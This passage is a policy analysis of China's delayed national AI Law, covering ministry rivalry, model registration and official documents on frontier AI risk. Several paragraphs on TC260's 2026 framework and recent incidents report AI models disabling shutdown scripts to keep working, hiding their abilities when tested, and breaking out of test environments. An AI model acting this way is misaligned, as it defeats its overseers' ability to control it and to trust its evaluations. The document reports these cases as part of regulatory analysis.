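Chinese ministries compete over AI. Sheehan describes how the CAC became the centre of AI regulation by getting its concerns onto the agenda of the Party's Central Committee, drafting the rules itself, and inviting other ministries to sign the final versions. Signing gave those ministries a stake in the rules and helped with enforcement. But the CAC exists mainly to control online content, and Sheehan doubted in 2023 that it could keep its lead as regulation moved on to vehicles, finance or advanced research.

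The signatures also show the rise of the NDRC. It did not sign the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms or deepfakes, but it was the second signatory of the final rules for generative AI, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy, with consequences for budgets and careers. They conclude that the NDRC was challenging the CAC's dominance. The NDRC also promoted reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy, especially business confidence, which gave it a reason to examine other ministries' rules.

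Power over AI rules remained divided in 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led nine other institutions in issuing rules on the ethical review of AI research on 2 April, and the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions eight days later. In July, the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised faster legislation on an "AI Law" (人工智能法), according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. The State Council had dropped that title. Jiang may have been speaking loosely, or the NDRC may want a single statute more than other ministries do, but no public document shows which.

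A comprehensive law would raise the question of which agency is in charge more directly than any of these rules did. The CASS scholars proposed a National AI Office to coordinate and supervise AI regulation. In the DigiChina forum, Shi explained that they hoped to avoid "nine dragons governing water", a Chinese expression for several agencies claiming authority over the same matter. Shi thought the office would need its own investigative and enforcement powers, and that lawmakers would also have to limit the powers of existing agencies. Chen expected this to be difficult because those agencies already regulated the industries and problems involved.

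Under the State Council's consent rule, agencies have leverage over bills that move duties between departments, so a draft with a strong AI office could easily get stuck. But nobody outside the government knows whether the official draft contained such an office or whether any ministry objected to it.

Sheehan predicted in 2023 that much of the wrangling over the law would be among the ministries, but he was describing how the law would be made and still expected a draft by the end of 2024. The DigiChina forum also predates the delay, by nearly two years. Jason Zhou, one of its contributors, works at Concordia AI, which later attributed the State Council's change of wording to a measured approach that put flexible rules first. Its account does not mention rivalry between agencies. Singer and Sheehan document the NDRC's rise and discuss the delay in the same paper, but they link the delay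 to the push for economic development.

None of these sources shows directly that rivalry held up the AI Law. The claim is an inference from how ministries usually behave, and China's privacy legislation gives some reason to believe it and some reason to doubt it. CASS scholars drafted a privacy law at a government office's request in 2005, but the effort stalled, and the Personal Information Protection Law took effect only in 2021, when most of the early draft was out of date. Scholars had also called for a dedicated data protection agency, but the legislature gave the CAC a coordinating role and let other regulators keep their own powers. Shi considers the resulting supervision fragmented. So the legislature can pass a major technology law without first settling which agency is in charge.

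Disagreements between agencies sometimes become public. Changhao reports that two ministries and the office of a central rural policy body told a legislative committee in 2025 that the time had come for an agricultural insurance law, while the financial regulator said it had not. No such record has emerged for the AI Law.

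## What does the missing law mean for frontier AI safety?

Frontier AI risks are severe dangers from the most capable models, such as loss of human control or help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. China regulates these models mainly when a company offers them to the public, and officials test them mostly for forbidden content. Chinese institutions have written a good deal about frontier risks since 2024, but mostly in documents that aren't legally binding. An AI law could make some of that guidance mandatory.

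### How a company registers a model

Registration under the 2023 rules on generative AI is the closest thing China has to a licence for AI models. It covers services offered to the public that could influence opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots.

The company's staff first check samples of the training data, put test questions to the model and write up the results. They send the report to the CAC's provincial office and give officials there access to the model. The provincial officials run their own tests and can tell the company to fix problems. Once satisfied, they forward the application to the national CAC, which decides whether the company can launch the service. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model goes through a lighter procedure with the provincial office.

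The self-assessment follows a 2025 national standard from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. The standard is recommended, not compulsory, according to *China AI Note*, a Beijing lawyer's guide to the rules in force (Duan, 2026). But a company that wants to register has little choice about following it, because officials use it to judge applications.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of personal rights, and answers too inaccurate for specialised uses such as medicine. The list includes threats to national security, and officials could treat instructions for a chemical weapon as one. But it does not include a model's ability to help make such weapons or to escape human control.

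In the 2024 document that preceded the standard, TC260 told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or replicate themselves, and to misuse for biological or chemical weapons. Removing that passage in 2025 changed little for companies, because it set no test, but it left the main document used for registration with no explicit mention of frontier risks.

Registration also comes too late to catch some dangers. The 2023 rules apply only to public services, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it. A model that refuses dangerous requests can also pass even if users could later remove its safeguards, because officials judge it by its answers.

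That matters in China because leading developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can download and modify. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, think China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track how they spread. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, they proposed a permanent assessment centre that would sort models by capability and by how widely they circulate. They saw no urgent need to regulate open models yet, but warned that a jump in capabilities could quickly change that.

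### Where frontier risks appear in official documents

Much of the official work on frontier risks comes from TC260 and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Few of the resulting documents bind developers.

| Instrument | Relevance to frontier risks | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, amended 2025 | General clause on AI risk prevention | The law is binding, but the clause adds no specific duties |
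| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Expert review of some high-risk research | Yes, as ministry rules |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Detecting and stopping improper behaviour by AI agents | No, official guidance |
| TC260 framework 3.0, September 2026 | Loss of control, deception, autonomous cyberattacks | No |
| CAICT benchmark 2.0, February 2026 | Tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse | No, companies volunteer |
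| Agent safety commitments, February 2026 | Promises by 13 companies | No |

TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. In the 2025 version, it added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 also made preventing loss of control a principle of AI governance. It added a scale of five risk levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

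TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The framework now treats loss of control as a present concern as well as a future one. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, or hid their abilities when they detected that they were being tested. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and may develop in ways that people can neither predict nor control.

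TC260 also acknowledges that users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy, a weakness that registration misses. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders have trouble checking how their safeguards work.

The committee still calls innovation the first priority, and on catastrophic risks it promises only to study principles that people could agree on. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the previous version was non-binding but might preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the CAC, which oversees the project, uses these updates to keep its influence without rushing out binding rules.

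Turning the framework into standards takes time. TC260 published a plan for standards based on the first version in January 2025, but by April 2026 it had not updated the plan to match the second version. In March 2026, it set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities TC260 published days later included agents and safety guardrails, but not biological weapons or loss of control as separate topics. An earlier TC260 guide to AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

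CAICT's interest in frontier risks has varied. It launched a safety benchmark in 2024, but the results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. A CAICT report from November 2025 discussed AI that resists alignment or develops self-awareness, but gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, according to AI Safety in China.

Three months later, CAICT added frontier risks to version 2.0 of the benchmark, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices, which rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks. CAICT anonymises its published results,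 so the public cannot see which company's model failed.

The ethics review measures have more legal force, and they can apply to research before a product exists. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the August 2025 draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* (2026) explains that higher-risk projects would need a second review by outside experts and follow-up reviews at least every six months. Emergency reviews would normally take no more than 72 hours.

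The draft's high-risk list included models that can mobilise public opinion, systems that combine humans and computers in ways that strongly affect behaviour or health, and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety is at stake. An advanced agent might fall into the last group. But none of these categories depends on whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so a dangerous general-purpose model might not be subject to the second review. Ministries issued the final trial version in April 2026.

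The agent guidelines, which the CAC issued with other agencies in May, are more practical. They tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They also say that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions.

The amended Cybersecurity Law ranks above all of these rules but adds little to what developers must do. According to Legal 500, its Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening risk prevention and supervision, but contains no detailed compliance obligations. The law does give regulators a statutory basis for writing stricter rules later.

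Some developers have taken precautions voluntarily. In its autumn 2026 briefs, Concordia AI reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks, and a new safety department at ByteDance. But the companies have no legal duty to keep these measures and can reverse them at any time.

### What a law could add

The scholars who want a comprehensive law have recently paid more attention to extreme risks. In spring 2026 the CASS group outlined ten changes for version 4.0 of its model law. One would require developers of foundation models to manage "extreme safety risks" throughout a model's life. Developers would have to monitor and assess these risks and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or by failures spreading between systems. The scheme also covers early warning and emergency response, and another change would extend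 the requirements to agents.

These duties would fill the largest gap in registration, because they would start before a company offered a model to the public. But CASS had released only the outline at that point, which left open which models the duties would cover, how much risk would be too much, and what would happen to a developer that failed to comply.

Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), who led the rival draft of 2024, moved in the same direction. In an article on research topics in AI law, they argued that more capable AI shifts risks from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". They called for frontier safety standards, warning systems, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. Because the article proposes research topics rather than draft clauses, it is better evidence of the group's priorities than of what it would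 put in a statute. Concordia AI noticed that several drafters of the CASS model law had also joined the CUPL effort as guest experts, which may explain some of the similarity.

Zhou Hui, who leads the CASS group, has also proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend dangerous AI work. The 2023 rules already let regulators order a company to suspend a public AI service if it refuses to correct violations. Zhou's proposal matters more for work the public never sees, such as training a new model or using it inside a company.

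The Chinese government could probably stop such a project without a new law. It has many informal ways to pressure companies, as the reported travel restrictions on DeepSeek's employees suggest. But a law could settle in advance who makes the decision and what evidence they need. That would help in an emergency, when ministries might otherwise lose time arguing over who had authority. The law could also protect companies from arbitrary orders if lawmakers defined "dangerous" reasonably narrowly.

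The Zhejiang draft reportedly prioritizes issues other than frontier risks. Under the Nanjing draft, whether frontier developers faced strong duties would depend on the regulations ministries wrote later.

### Would an earlier law have been better?

China's gradual approach demands little of frontier developers, even by the account of Zhang Linghan, who defended it. In an interview quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang explained that the rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The rules rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government in time, although commercial pressure gives companies reasons to do neither.

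Meanwhile, the models have become more dangerous. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. The same month, Concordia AI said the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. In May, it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but those against loss of control had stagnated.

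The case for waiting is that regulators can update standards and registration much faster than the legislature can amend a law. TC260 has revised its framework every September, whereas the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 2017, got its AI clause only in 2025. *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk based on Concordia AI's research, suggested that regulators could add checks on whether models help with biological weapons to the self-assessments companies already file, which would not require a new statute.

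Beijing may build on the existing system in this way. On 29 June 2026 a State Council meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang called for better rules on AI testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) took this to mean that Beijing was "getting ready to gate model releases". The title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) suggests that registration could serve as the gate.

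So far, however, regulators have used this flexibility both to expand and to narrow what they cover. TC260 removed its warning about deception and weapons from the document on which registration is based in the same year that it expanded its discussion of loss of control in the voluntary framework. CAICT narrowed its published tests in 2025 and broadened its benchmark in 2026. A statute would make it harder to drop such requirements quietly, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct.

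An early law might not have contained those requirements anyway. The 2024 CUPL-led draft was Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. CSET's introduction to its translation highlights liability for misuse and the use of copyrighted material in training. Extreme risks became much more prominent in the scholars' proposals two years later. A law passed in 2024 might have concentrated on the problems that companies and courts already faced.

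An early law could still have helped frontier safety. The special duties for foundation models in the first CASS draft, or the stronger oversight of advanced AI in the CUPL draft, could have given regulators a legal basis for adding tests for dangerous capabilities later. The delay has probably improved what experts would now put in a law, but developers have not had those duties in the meantime.

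Concordia AI concluded in spring 2026 that a national AI law, if one is coming, is now more likely to cover extreme risks. It based this on the new proposals from CASS and CUPL, and cautioned that nobody knew whether or when a comprehensive law would appear. Scholars' proposals also may not match what ministries will accept.

Later official statements further support the prediction. In July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". TC260 repeated that aim in its September framework and called for laws, regulations, monitoring and emergency response to prevent loss of control. But when the NDRC promised "foundational" legislation in November, it listed safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI as a separate task. Beijing could therefore pass its AI law and still leave detailed rules on frontier risks to standards, which would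 bind developers only if the law or later regulations required compliance.
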